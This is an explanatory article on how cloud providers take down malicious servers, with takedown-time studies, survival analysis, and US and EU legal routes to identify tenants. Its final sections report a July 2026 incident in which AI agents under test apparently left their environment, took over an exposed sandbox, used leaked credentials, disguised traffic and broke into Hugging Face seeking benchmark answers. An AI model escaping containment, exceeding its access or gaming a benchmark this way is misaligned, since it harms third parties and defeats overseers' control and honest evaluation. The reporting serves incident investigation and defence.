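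The Act also requires online platforms, which distribute their users' content to the public, to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers. These are expert organisations appointed by national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators. A company that only rents out virtual machines probably doesn't have this duty, but it can choose to prioritise certain reporters, as M3AAWG recommends.

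Bijmans and colleagues consider trusted flaggers promising but question whether each country should appoint its own. Copyright law differs between countries, but a malware server does the same harm in all of them, and 27 national flaggers could repeat work that Spamhaus already does.

The study's data end in 2020, so they can't show whether the Act has changed anything. But they suggest that being a trusted reporter may not be enough to get a report acted on. The British and Dutch hotlines for child abuse material were among the most established reporters in the study, yet only 16% and 24% of their reports led to a notice.

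## How long takedowns of botnet servers take

Published takedown times for malicious servers and domains range from about an hour to several days. Part of the difference arises because researchers start and stop the clock at different events and don't all handle servers still online at the end of the study in the same way.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose that an attacker rents a command-and-control (C2) server, and that this happens:

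| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| An infected machine contacts the server for the first time | Monday, 08:00 |
| A researcher puts the server on a blocklist | Monday, 20:00 |
| A victim reports it to the provider | Tuesday, 08:00 |
| The provider notifies the tenant | Wednesday, 11:30 |
| The server stops answering | Thursday, 08:00 |

In this example, the server was in use for 72 hours. A study would record 60 hours if it measured from the blocklist entry, or 48 if it measured from the report. The 27.5-hour median at the Dutch hosting company covers only the time from the report to the notice. If the notice came 27.5 hours after the report here, the server would stay up for another 20.5 hours.

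The end of the measured period is harder to interpret. A server may stop answering because the provider suspended it, the tenant cleaned it, or the attacker had finished with it. These look the same from outside, so most "takedown times" measure the time until the server stopped answering, whatever the reason. A study that monitors only the domain may also record an end time while the server is still running.

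### Servers that outlive the study

Some servers are usually still running when a study ends, so the researchers know only that these servers lasted until the last check. Statisticians call these observations censored. Leaving these servers out makes takedowns look faster than they are, because it removes the slowest cases. Counting them as taken down on the last day also underestimates how long takedowns take.

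Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, counts each server for as long as somebody was watching it. At each time t_i when servers disappear, let n_i be the number under observation just beforehand and d_i the number that disappear. The estimated share still alive at time t is the product of these terms for every t_i up to t:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i)

Suppose a researcher reports ten servers and watches them for 14 days. Six disappear and three are still running at the end. The researcher loses track of the tenth after three days, when its domain moves behind a reverse proxy.

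| Day | Servers under observation | Servers that disappear | Estimated share still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 36% |

The share falls below half on day 4, so the median lifetime is four days. Counting only the six servers that disappeared would give a median of 1.5 days.

The mean is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the three remaining servers keep running. Within the 14 days, the ten servers ran for an estimated 6.9 days on average, so the full mean must be higher. If the provider hosting one of the remaining servers ignores abuse reports, that server could run for a year and raise the mean by weeks without changing the median. This is why means in takedown studies are usually well above medians.

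The method assumes that servers the researcher can no longer observe last about as long as the others. If attackers tend to hide their longest-lived servers behind proxies, the estimate will be too low.

### Reports from strangers

In *Driving in the Cloud*, Nappa, Rafique and Caballero (2013) studied drive-by downloads and what happens when somebody reports them. In a drive-by download, an exploit server attacks the browser of anyone who visits it and installs malware. The exploit server acts before a C2 server takes over, but attackers can rent both from the same companies.

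Over 11 months, Nappa and colleagues tracked close to 500 exploit servers. Their software tried to download malware from each one about once an hour. After six failures, it marked the server as offline and checked it every two days, then counted it as dead after three more failures. The software identified servers by IP address. If all of a server's known domains stopped working, it looked for others in passive DNS records, and if it found none, it kept trying the IP address. The software therefore didn't count a server as dead just because a registrar had suspended its domain.

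The median botnet server lasted 16 hours, but attackers kept replacing lost servers with copies. Operations with more than one server lasted a median of 5.5 days, and some went on for months. Over 60% of the servers were at cloud hosting services, where a virtual private server cost as little as $10 a month. Some providers billed by the day, so an attacker who lost a server might lose less than a dollar.

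The researchers then reported 19 servers to the companies responsible. They got no reply to 61% of their reports, and the servers lived for another 4.3 days on average. (61% isn't a possible share of 19, so the number of reports must have been slightly different.)

The 19 reported servers had already outlasted most of the others, so the gap between their 4.3-day mean and the 16-hour median is not evidence that reporting keeps servers alive. The mean also comes from a small group, and one or two servers that stayed up unusually long could account for much of it. Measuring how much time the reports saved would require a matched group of servers that nobody had reported.

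The study is more than 13 years old, so its takedown times are out of date. I expect the economics have held up better, because renting a server for a few hours has become easier.

### Blocklisted pages and domains

In the second quarter of 2021, Bayer and colleagues measured how long malicious web pages stayed online, on a much larger scale. They started timing each page when its address appeared on a blocklist. Software checked the page immediately, then after 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours, 24 hours and 48 hours, and then weekly, for a total of twelve checks.

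| Domain ending | Phishing domains | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| .ir | 3,476 | 0 hours | 4 hours |
| .tk | 1,460 | 1 hour | 16 hours |
| .com | 20,577 | 12 hours | 52 hours |
| .cn | 454 | 48 hours | 87 hours |
| .shop | 733 | 48 hours | 109 hours |

The medians are less precise than they look. The .ir median is zero because at least half of those pages disappeared within five minutes, so the recorded time seems to be the time of the last check at which the page was still up. If so, the true median for .com was between 12 and 24 hours, and a recorded median of 48 hours could mean anything up to about nine days.

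If a page were equally likely to disappear in every hour, its mean lifetime would be 1.44 times the median (1 ÷ ln 2). For .com, that would be 17 to 35 hours, well below the actual mean of 52. Pages that survive the first day evidently tend to stay up for a long time.

The median can also be higher than the mean. Phishing domains from one registrar, West263 International, had a median of 14 days and a mean of just under 11, though there were only 95 of them.

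The .tk domains show how much time a provider can save by not warning customers before a takedown. The company Freenom gave away names under .tk and four other country endings. People who took a free name were only "users" of it, so Freenom could withdraw it without warning them. The median takedown time across all five endings was one hour.

Large cloud companies appear in these data mainly as registrars. The median takedown time was two days for phishing domains registered through Google (129 domains) and Alibaba Cloud's Beijing company (169), and six hours for those registered through NameCheap (5,774). These figures don't show how quickly Google or Alibaba shuts down a rented server, because a different team does that.

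Bayer and colleagues studied 13,249 web addresses from URLhaus, a public list of sites that distribute malware. Four days after being listed, about 32% of the addresses under .net and 47% of those under Brazil's .br were still up. Many domains that spread malware belong to legitimate businesses, and waiting for the owners to clean their websites may explain part of the delay.

### What an extra report adds

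In *INFERMAL* (2025), Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues compared domains they had reported with ones they hadn't, which the exploit-server study couldn't do. They collected 14,474 domains that phishers had registered between August 2023 and January 2024 or shortly before, and reported 768 of them to the registrars.

The reported domains lasted an average of 70 minutes after blocklisting, and the unreported ones lasted 61. The longest-lived domain in each group lasted 17 or 18 hours. Reporting therefore did not visibly shorten the time that domains stayed up.

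Nosyk and colleagues suggest that the registrars already subscribed to the blocklists, or that other people were reporting the same domains. Either would mean that the experiment measured the effect of telling a registrar something it already knew. But if a company finds a C2 server nobody else has noticed, work on the takedown may not begin until the company reports it.

An average of about an hour also seems very fast compared with the 2021 figures. Registrars may have improved, but the researchers also chose their domains differently. They included a domain only if a registrar or registry had disabled it within a month. This leaves out the slowest cases, the same mistake as in the ten-server example. They had a good reason, since a domain that stays registered may belong to a legitimate business whose website was hacked. But it means 61 minutes is the average only for domains disabled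 within a month, and a victim who has just sent a report can't know whether theirs will be one of them.

Takedown times also varied by registrar. Three of those notified had medians of a few minutes, while another took nearly four and a half hours. All of these times measure how long it took for the domain to stop working, whether or not the server behind it was still running.

### Whether attackers avoid fast providers

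If attackers preferred slow providers, quick takedowns would drive them away. In *The Role of Hosting Providers in Fighting Command and Control Infrastructure*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Gañán and colleagues (2017) tested whether attackers had this preference, using 11,544 C2 domains from botnets that had attacked banks and their customers. The data covered 2009 to 2016 and came from ZeusTracker, a public tracker of the Zeus malware, and from a security company's honeypots.

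Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues built a statistical model of how many command-and-control (C2) domains each of about 45,000 hosting providers had. A provider's size explained about 71% of the variation. Providers differed significantly in how quickly they took C2 domains down, but adding this to the model explained only another 1%. The researchers conclude that attackers have little or no preference for slow providers.

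Nappa and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that people who run exploit servers favour companies that neglect abuse reports. The later study is better evidence on this point because it compares providers systematically, although it covers C2 servers instead of exploit servers. Nosyk and colleagues also found that a registrar's speed had almost no relation to how many phishing domains it attracted. They note that even a short-lived phishing page can collect valuable passwords.

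Quick takedowns can still protect victims. If a provider gets λ new C2 servers a day and each lasts W days on average, the number running at any time is:

L = λ × W

If a provider gets two new botnet servers a day and needs 4.3 days to take each one down, it will have between eight and nine running at once, compared with two if it needs only one day.

This assumes that attackers don't respond. If an attacker wants ten servers running, he will replace each one he loses, and L will stay at ten however fast the provider acts. Cutting the average lifetime from four days to one then only makes him rent ten servers a day instead of two or three. At a dollar each, he can probably afford that. Faster takedowns help most when replacing a server is expensive or when infected machines can't find the new one.

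### Newer figures for large clouds

More recent sources count malicious servers and domains at large clouds but don't measure how long they take to be removed. Spamhaus' *Networks hosting botnet C&Cs* (2025) reports that the same networks keep appearing in its top 20 for C2 servers, with Alibaba and Tencent alternating in the top two places. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found 218,808 attack domains on one of Amazon's networks, about 16% of its total, and 587,784 on Cloudflare's.

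A high count of malicious servers doesn't necessarily mean that a provider takes them down slowly. By the formula above, the count can be high because the provider gets many new ones or because it leaves them up. A count over a long period is an even weaker measure of speed. The 2026 study attributes the large numbers to attackers' preference for reputable networks, but provider size alone could produce much the same ranking, as it did for the banking botnets.

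In Bayer and colleagues' 2021 data, the ranking changed considerably when they adjusted for network size. Google's network had 390 C2 domains and one of Amazon's had 149, which in each case is about one or fewer per 10,000 domains hosted there. Steadfast, a much smaller company, had 1,490, or 117 per 10,000.

The counts also mix servers with different purposes. *The Role of Cloud Services in Malicious Software*, by Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, looked for contact with Amazon EC2 in malware samples from 2008 to 2014. It describes criminals using clouds for exploit servers, C2 servers, redirectors that hide the attacker's location, and drop zones that store stolen data. An attacker may need a few minutes to replace a redirector, but he could lose everything he has stolen if a drop zone is removed.

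### When the provider detects the server itself

A provider that finds a malicious server on its own network doesn't have to wait for a report or decide whether to trust the sender. The Dutch hosting company did this for denial-of-service attacks.

Amazon finds C2 servers on a larger scale with MadPot, its system of honeypots. When malware attacks a honeypot, Amazon can run the malware in isolation and see which C2 server it contacts. If the server is on AWS, Amazon can shut it down. If it is elsewhere, Amazon has to report it to the provider hosting it, though Amazon's reports probably get more attention than a stranger's.

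In a 2023 blog post, AWS claimed that attackers' scans find a new sensor within about 90 seconds and that someone tries to break into it within three minutes on average. These figures measure how fast attackers act, not how long a C2 server stays up after the first attack. AWS also said that in the first quarter of 2023 it had reported nearly a thousand C2 servers to other hosting companies and registrars.

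Sensors work best against malware that attacks machines indiscriminately. An intruder who rents one server to attack one company may never touch a honeypot, in which case the provider has to rely on the victim's report.

### Coordinated seizures

Removing servers one at a time gives the attacker a chance to replace each one. In a coordinated seizure, companies and police try to take so many servers and domains at once that infected machines have nowhere left to connect.

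Microsoft's action against Lumma in May 2025 is one example. Lumma was malware that stole passwords and other data, and its developers rented it to other criminals. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before the seizure.

The preparation took months. ESET, a security company that contributed to the operation, tracked 3,353 of Lumma's C2 domains between June 2024 and the start of May 2025, or about 74 new ones a week. Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a US federal court on 13 May and announced on 21 May that about 2,300 domains had been seized, suspended or blocked. Lumma had been adding roughly that many every seven months.

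The seizures themselves were much faster. On 19 May, the US Justice Department seized two domains that Lumma's customers used to log in. The next day, Lumma's administrators told customers about three replacements, and the department seized those on 21 May. Once the investigators had the evidence and the legal procedure in place, they could seize a new domain in about a day.

Lumma came back within weeks of the takedown. The security company Trend Micro reported that the number of accounts Lumma targeted returned to near its usual level between June and July. The developers were still free and still had customers, so they mainly had to replace the servers and domains.

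Other operations have reacted differently. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) used records of malware downloads from 2015 and 2016 to follow several malware operations over a year that included attempts to take them down. Some responses fitted patterns that criminologists know from other crimes, such as displacement, in which offenders move elsewhere, and defiance, in which they offend more after being punished. But responses varied a good deal between operations, so Lumma's quick return is a poor guide to how the next botnet will respond.

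The times from these studies and cases measure different things, so the table gives the clock for each:

| Route | Clock | Median or range | Source | Year published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | Lifetime of an exploit server | Median 16 hours | Nappa and colleagues | 2013 |
| Stranger's report | Report to disappearance, long-lived exploit servers | Mean 4.3 days | Nappa and colleagues | 2013 |
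| Blocklist | Listing to disappearance, .com phishing pages | Median 12 hours, mean 52 hours | Bayer and colleagues | 2022 |
| Blocklist | Listing to disappearance, malware pages | 32% (.net) to 47% (.br) still up after 4 days | Bayer and colleagues | 2022 |
| Blocklist alone | Listing to loss of the domain, if within a month | Mean 61 minutes | Nosyk and colleagues | 2025 |
| Blocklist and stranger's report | Listing to loss of the domain, if within a month | Mean 70 minutes | Nosyk and colleagues | 2025 |
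| Provider's own detection | New sensor to first attempted break-in (not a takedown time) | Mean 3 minutes, company claim | AWS | 2023 |
| Coordinated seizure | Lawsuit to announcement, Lumma | 8 days, after months of preparation | Microsoft | 2025 |
| Coordinated seizure | Seizure to near-normal activity, Lumma | About 1 to 2 months | Trend Micro | 2025 |

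## Getting from the account to a named person or organisation

An abuse desk can shut down an instance without knowing who controls it, but a victim who wants to sue or a prosecutor looking for a suspect needs a name. The tenant's account is usually the first place to look.

### What the provider knows about a tenant

A provider typically has the name, email address, phone number and payment details that the tenant gave at sign-up. It also collects information as the tenant uses the account, such as login times, the IP addresses used to log in, and messages to support staff.

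The European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, includes a form for requesting such records. The form has boxes for copies of the customer's documents, the method the provider used to verify the customer's identity, card details, backup email addresses, purchase history and support tickets. Few providers will have all of these. The Regulation's definition of subscriber data refers to the "provided name", which may be false, as it was when Alrwais and colleagues rented their servers.

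Attackers can also pay with a stolen card, break into somebody else's account, or rent through a shell company, which has no real business and hides its owner. Each method spoils different records:

| Record | Stolen card | Hacked account | Shell company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Invented, or the cardholder's | The real tenant's | The company's |
| Payment | Leads to the cardholder | Leads to the real tenant | Leads to the company's bank |
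| Email and phone | Probably the attacker's | The real tenant's, unless the attacker changed them | The attacker's or an agent's |
| Login addresses | The attacker's or a proxy's | Some the tenant's, some the attacker's or a proxy's | The attacker's or a proxy's |
| Support messages | The attacker's | Mostly the real tenant's | The attacker's or an agent's |

A hacked account is the most misleading kind of account because nearly all the information in it is true. If an intruder got into a bakery's cloud account, an investigator would find a real business with years of regular payments. The best clue would be a login from an IP address the bakery had never used.

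If the customer is a shell company, tracing the payment may reveal more than the sign-up form does. Banks generally have to check who owns a company before opening an account for it, so the bank may know the owner's name even if the cloud provider never asked for it.

### Who can get the records

The victim usually can't get the account holder's details from a provider such as AWS without that customer's permission. A bakery whose server was hacked might give permission, but an attacker who rents his own server won't. AWS refers government authorities who want customer information to its Law Enforcement Guidelines, which set out a separate procedure from abuse reporting.

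A victim without permission therefore has to go to the police or a court. In the United States, for example, a company can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let it send the provider a subpoena, which is a formal demand for evidence.

According to the US Justice Department's *Quick Reference Guide*, an excerpt from one of its older manuals, American law bars a provider that serves the public from volunteering subscriber information to the government unless an exception applies. That restriction doesn't apply to disclosures to private victims, so AWS's refusal to give victims a customer's name is mainly its own policy.

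### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act governs how American authorities get records from cloud providers. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the part of the Act on compulsory disclosure, sets different requirements for different kinds of data:

| What investigators want | What they need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, start date, services used, assigned network address, payment source | A subpoena |
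| Other account records, which would include flow logs | A court order or warrant |
| Files on the instance | Usually a warrant |

A prosecutor can obtain a grand jury subpoena without first convincing a judge that the records matter. To get the court order, the government must present specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The government doesn't have to notify the tenant when it obtains account records either way.

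The list of records available by subpoena includes "any temporarily assigned network address". This clearly covers the public address a cloud provider temporarily assigns to an instance. It less clearly covers the address somebody logged in from, because another company assigned that one, so a cautious investigator might get a court order for the login records.

Investigators can also ask the provider to preserve its records while they prepare a subpoena or apply for an order. They don't need a court's approval to make this request. The provider must then keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. A request that arrives in time can save an allocation record that the provider would otherwise delete.

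Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2702*, a provider may give information to the government without a subpoena or order if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Separate emergency exceptions cover the contents of communications and customer records.

An attack that stopped a hospital from treating patients would probably qualify for the exception, but password guessing against a shop's website hardly would, even if the shop was losing a lot of money. The provider decides whether to disclose anything, and the exception lets it tell a government agency, not the hospital.

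The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* requires the Justice Department to count the accounts about which it receives emergency disclosures. Cloud companies publish counts of government requests in transparency reports. These counts can show how often a provider handed over data, but not how often the data identified the attacker.

### Why requests to other countries took so long

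If the provider is in another country, investigators have traditionally used mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence for it. For example, a German prosecutor's request for an American provider's records may have to go through authorities in both countries. The American authorities then have to obtain the records under US law and send their reply back through the same offices.

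The European Commission's *E-evidence* gives an average of 10 months for this procedure. Within the EU, authorities could use a European Investigation Order instead, which took up to 120 days.

The e-Evidence Regulation attributes some of the difficulty to requests being concentrated in countries where many providers are based. The number of requests has also multiplied as people use more online services. The next lead may have disappeared by the time an answer arrives. Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence Regulation* adds that the delay sometimes discourages authorities from asking at all, so the average delay for completed requests doesn't reflect all of the harm.

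According to EUbusiness, the Commission claimed when it proposed the new rules that almost two thirds of crimes with electronic evidence in another country couldn't be properly investigated or prosecuted. It mainly blamed slow procedures and differing national laws. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, so the figure deserves some caution.

Some American providers already voluntarily answered direct requests from European authorities for data other than the contents of communications. This could be much faster, but it depended on the company's willingness to help.

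### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one EU country to send a European Production Order directly to a provider's representative in another. The Regulation covers cloud hosts, domain registrars and companies that assign IP addresses. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) explains that a provider from outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative, and that the rules apply wherever the provider stores the data.

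A prosecutor can order a provider to hand over subscriber data for any criminal offence. The same applies to IP addresses, source ports and times if the sole purpose is to identify the user. An order requires a judge if it covers other traffic data, such as a list of everyone the instance contacted, or content, such as the files on the instance. The offence must then also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a specified list, which includes attacks on information systems.

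Which set of rules applies to a login record therefore depends on why the prosecutor wants it. A prosecutor can request the source address and time without a judge's approval if the aim is only to identify who logged in, but needs approval to request the same record as part of reconstructing the tenant's activity.

The provider must preserve the data as soon as it receives the order and normally deliver them within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The Regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to somebody's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose disruption would create such a threat. If there is no time to get approval, an investigating authority can sometimes order subscriber data first and seek approval within 48 hours. Unlike the American exception, this procedure compels the provider to answer.

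The order form has a field for IP addresses and times, including the time zone, but no separate field for the source port. An investigator tracing shared egress should write the port under "Other". If the provider can't identify the data from the form, it can ask the issuing authority for clarification. The authority has up to five days to reply, and the provider's deadline doesn't apply until it gets an answer.

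An authority that isn't ready to request the data can order the provider to preserve it for 60 days, and can extend the order by 30 days. National law must allow fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for providers that ignore either type of order. But an order covers only data the provider has when the order arrives. The Regulation doesn't require providers to keep records in general, verify names or decrypt files.

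Orders for a tenant's name have fewer safeguards than orders for content. The authorities in the provider's country don't get a notice that would let them object, and the tenant may find out only afterwards. Loksa (2026), in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force*, points out that providers generally have no independent remedy against an order. But providers can ask for clarification and raise certain conflicts with foreign law.

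Such conflicts are a particular problem for American companies. In its findings in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, Congress recognises that one country's law may require disclosure that another's prohibits, and recommends international agreements. The EU and the United States began negotiating such an agreement in September 2019 and hadn't finished by July 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Better access to e-evidence to fight crime*. Requests for a tenant's name should cause fewer problems than requests for the contents of an instance, since American law already lets providers share some non-content records with foreign authorities.

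The number of orders may also be a problem. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) reports a minister's estimate that more than 600 providers could name a representative in Ireland, which might bring in hundreds of thousands of orders a year. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues* (2026) reports that in February Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, was still finding problems with notifications, deadlines and differing national arrangements. It is too early to know how often providers will meet the 10-day legal limit.

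### What a shorter wait changes

A shorter wait makes the most difference when an attacker has gone through several providers. Suppose that an investigator needs an answer from each provider to find the next one. If each answer takes T days, the request to the k-th provider goes out on day:

(k − 1) × T

Suppose also that the attacker used all the machines on the same night, and that the investigator sends the first request the next morning:

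| Request | If each answer takes 10 days | If each takes 120 days | If each takes 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Second provider | Day 10 | Day 120 | About day 300 |
| Third provider | Day 20 | Day 240 | About day 600 |
| Third answer | Day 30 | Day 360 | About day 900 |

If every provider deletes its records after 90 days, the investigator can reach the third provider only in the first case. With either of the longer waits, the second provider has already deleted the records the investigator needs. A preservation request doesn't help there, because the investigator doesn't yet know which provider to ask.

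The 90 days are an assumption, and real requests also take time to prepare. An attacker can still defeat the faster procedure by using a provider it does not cover, or one that keeps no useful records.

### Rules that would make providers check identities

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that cloud providers check the identities of their foreign customers. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) explains that the rule would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services. They would also have to verify customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. This requirement is the most likely to help identify who is behind a shell company.

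BIS presented the proposal as a way to stop foreign attackers from using American cloud infrastructure, and compared it with "know your customer" requirements in other industries. It would help with tracing because the provider would have checked the customer's name before the attack, so a subpoena could return more than the details the customer typed into a form.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* isn't in force. Comments were due by 29 April 2024, and in May 2026 AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed, though its entries may be out of date. By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order on AI, one of the two behind the proposal. If the department adopted the rule, providers would have a year to set up their identification programmes, according to Mondaq.

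Complying with the proposed rule could be expensive. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* calls it a "substantial new compliance regime". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* says it would cover a wide range of companies that provide processing, storage or networks. Both law firms advise companies that might have to comply, and neither description is an estimate of the cost. A small reseller would probably find the checks harder to afford than Amazon would.

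Checking customers' identities also intrudes on their privacy. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, and most have done nothing wrong. If the provider keeps identity documents, an intruder could steal them and use them to open accounts elsewhere.

Attackers could get around the rule by posing as Americans, using stolen documents, hiring someone to open an account, renting from a company the rule doesn't cover, or breaking into an account whose owner had passed every check. The rule would probably stop careless attackers and make new accounts more expensive for the rest, which is useful even if it doesn't identify the most capable ones.

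### If an AI agent used someone else's credentials

Suppose that an AI agent obtains the bakery's cloud password and starts a new instance in its account. Some agents used other people's credentials in the 2026 intrusions. The legal routes would give investigators the following:

| Route | What it would probably yield |
|---|---|
| Subpoena or EU order for subscriber data | The bakery's name, address and payment details |
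| Request for login records | The address from which the agent connected, and when |
| Order for flow logs | The addresses the new instance contacted |
| Warrant or EU order for content | Files the agent left on the instance |
| Emergency disclosure | Some of the same records, sooner |
| Mutual legal assistance | The same records, perhaps months later |
| Customer-identification rule | A verified identity for the bakery's owner, if the rule covered the bakery |

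A verified identity could make things worse if investigators treated it as proof that the bakery was responsible. The login records would help more. If the agent used an access key instead of a password, a record of which key it used could also help, since the bakery may remember where it stored that key.

If the agent's model was running on an AI company's servers, the flow logs might show connections to that company. The company could look for the customer account behind those connections, though the agent might be using stolen credentials for that account too. If the model was running on the rented instance, there might be no AI company to ask. Files on the instance could include instructions from a person, but an investigator would still have to find out who wrote them.

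Neither the American nor the European procedure requires proof that a human typed the commands. But an EU order does require criminal proceedings about a specific offence that has already taken place. An agent can't stand trial, and many computer crimes require intent, so a prosecution could fail if nobody meant the agent to break in. Investigators usually wouldn't know that at the start, and an unexplained login to the bakery's account would give them reason to look for a human suspect. The Regulation also allows orders when a company could be criminally liable.

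To find the agent's operator, investigators would have to take the IP address used to log in to the account to the next provider and ask which customer was using it. They could learn the developer's name if the agent had connected from a machine the developer rented, but if it had connected through another stolen account, they would get the name of another victim.

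## How AI agents' intrusions were traced in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can run programs and use other tools to carry out a task. OpenAI was testing these agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents left their test environment and apparently searched Hugging Face for the benchmark's answers.

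Hugging Face stopped the AI agents without knowing whose they were. It found out a week later, when OpenAI contacted it about what seemed to be a separate problem.

### The trails in Hugging Face's records

The agents did much of their work from a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company in New York, had left open to the internet. In *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, says that anyone could run code in the sandbox, but that nobody had broken into Modal's own platform. Modal was therefore the provider, its customer was the tenant, and OpenAI was the operator, although nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to use the sandbox.

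Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems, and the last from 14:14 on 13 July. By then Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's account by the IT firm noze.

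It isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July. Both could be right if software raised an alarm on Saturday and staff understood it on Monday. noze notes that several security tools had detected something, but that nobody connected the signals while the attack was running.

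An investigator at Hugging Face would have had several trails to follow, most of which led to people who had done nothing wrong. For example, the agents used the platform accounts of customers whose credentials had leaked. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset.

Outgoing traffic was hardly more helpful. The agents exchanged commands and results with the compromised machines through public services instead of setting up their own C2 server. According to noze, these services were paste sites, datasets on Hugging Face itself, and more than a hundred disposable addresses at a service that records web requests. Flow logs would have shown Hugging Face's machines connecting to reputable companies, including Hugging Face. An RDAP lookup would have correctly named each company but wouldn't have helped identify the attacker.

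The datasets probably left a better trail. The agents used the sandbox to read the stolen output, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. A website normally logs the address of anyone who fetches a dataset, so Hugging Face should have had the sandbox's public address or a shared address that the sandbox used. On 12 July, the agents also used a stolen key to connect the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, which may have left a second record.

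The passages Schneier quotes don't explain how Hugging Face found the sandbox, so an address may not have led there. They do say the sandbox had "no direct network path" to the attacked cluster. At least until the agents joined the private network, that rules out the simplest case, in which the attacked machines' flow logs contain the attacker's address.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, evidence that most victims never see, and compared them with its own logs. It's unclear whether Modal or its customer helped. Hugging Face may not have needed help, since anyone could run code in the sandbox, but that is a guess.

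Reading so many actions by hand wasn't practical. Hugging Face first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked material full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it says usually takes days. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encryption key.

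### The tenant behind the sandbox

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed source who tied the sandbox to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark. Modal declined to comment on the link, but OpenAI's later report also describes the sandbox as a CyberGym application.

The tenant was therefore connected with the attack but took no part in it. An investigator who got the name from Modal would have found people who publish tests of hacking ability and whose application had been running attack commands. The investigator could easily have suspected them, as with the Iranian hackers whose servers Turla used. What the intruder had taken should have cleared them. The only customer content that the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, and CyberGym's developers would have had little reason to steal answers they already had.

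The name would also have been a useful clue, because it suggested that the attacker was taking the test. Hugging Face already suspected something similar. It wrote in its 16 July disclosure that the agents seemed to run on software made for security research, and that it didn't know which model they used.

Hugging Face later changed its description of the sandbox. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's post on a discussion site, quotes a version in which the sandbox is "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". Schneier quotes a later version in which "a user" of the provider hosts it. The later version clearly distinguishes the provider from its customer, which mattered to Modal because the earlier one could suggest that somebody had broken into its platform.

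Modal could presumably have found the customer in its records and stopped the sandbox without knowing anything about OpenAI. It is unclear whether anyone asked it to. Neither Modal's note on the incident nor Bubna's statement to Nolan mentions an abuse report, when the company learned of the misuse, or what it did about the sandbox. In the note, Modal explains that the application was the customer's own and advises customers to require a login and restrict outgoing traffic.

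The two companies also date the start of the misuse differently. In Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, the agents had full control of the sandbox from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. In OpenAI's timeline, they first ran code there at 08:30, and full control was confirmed only at 11:34. But OpenAI's timeline also shows that agents were sharing instructions for getting in at 03:32, so Hugging Face's earlier time is plausible.

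This difference wouldn't have stopped Modal from identifying the tenant, assuming the same customer ran the application throughout. Finding the right instance would have been harder. Hugging Face describes short-lived environments that each started from scratch, so a search four hours off could have returned the wrong one.

### How the two companies' evidence matched

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer. It wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this inquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.)

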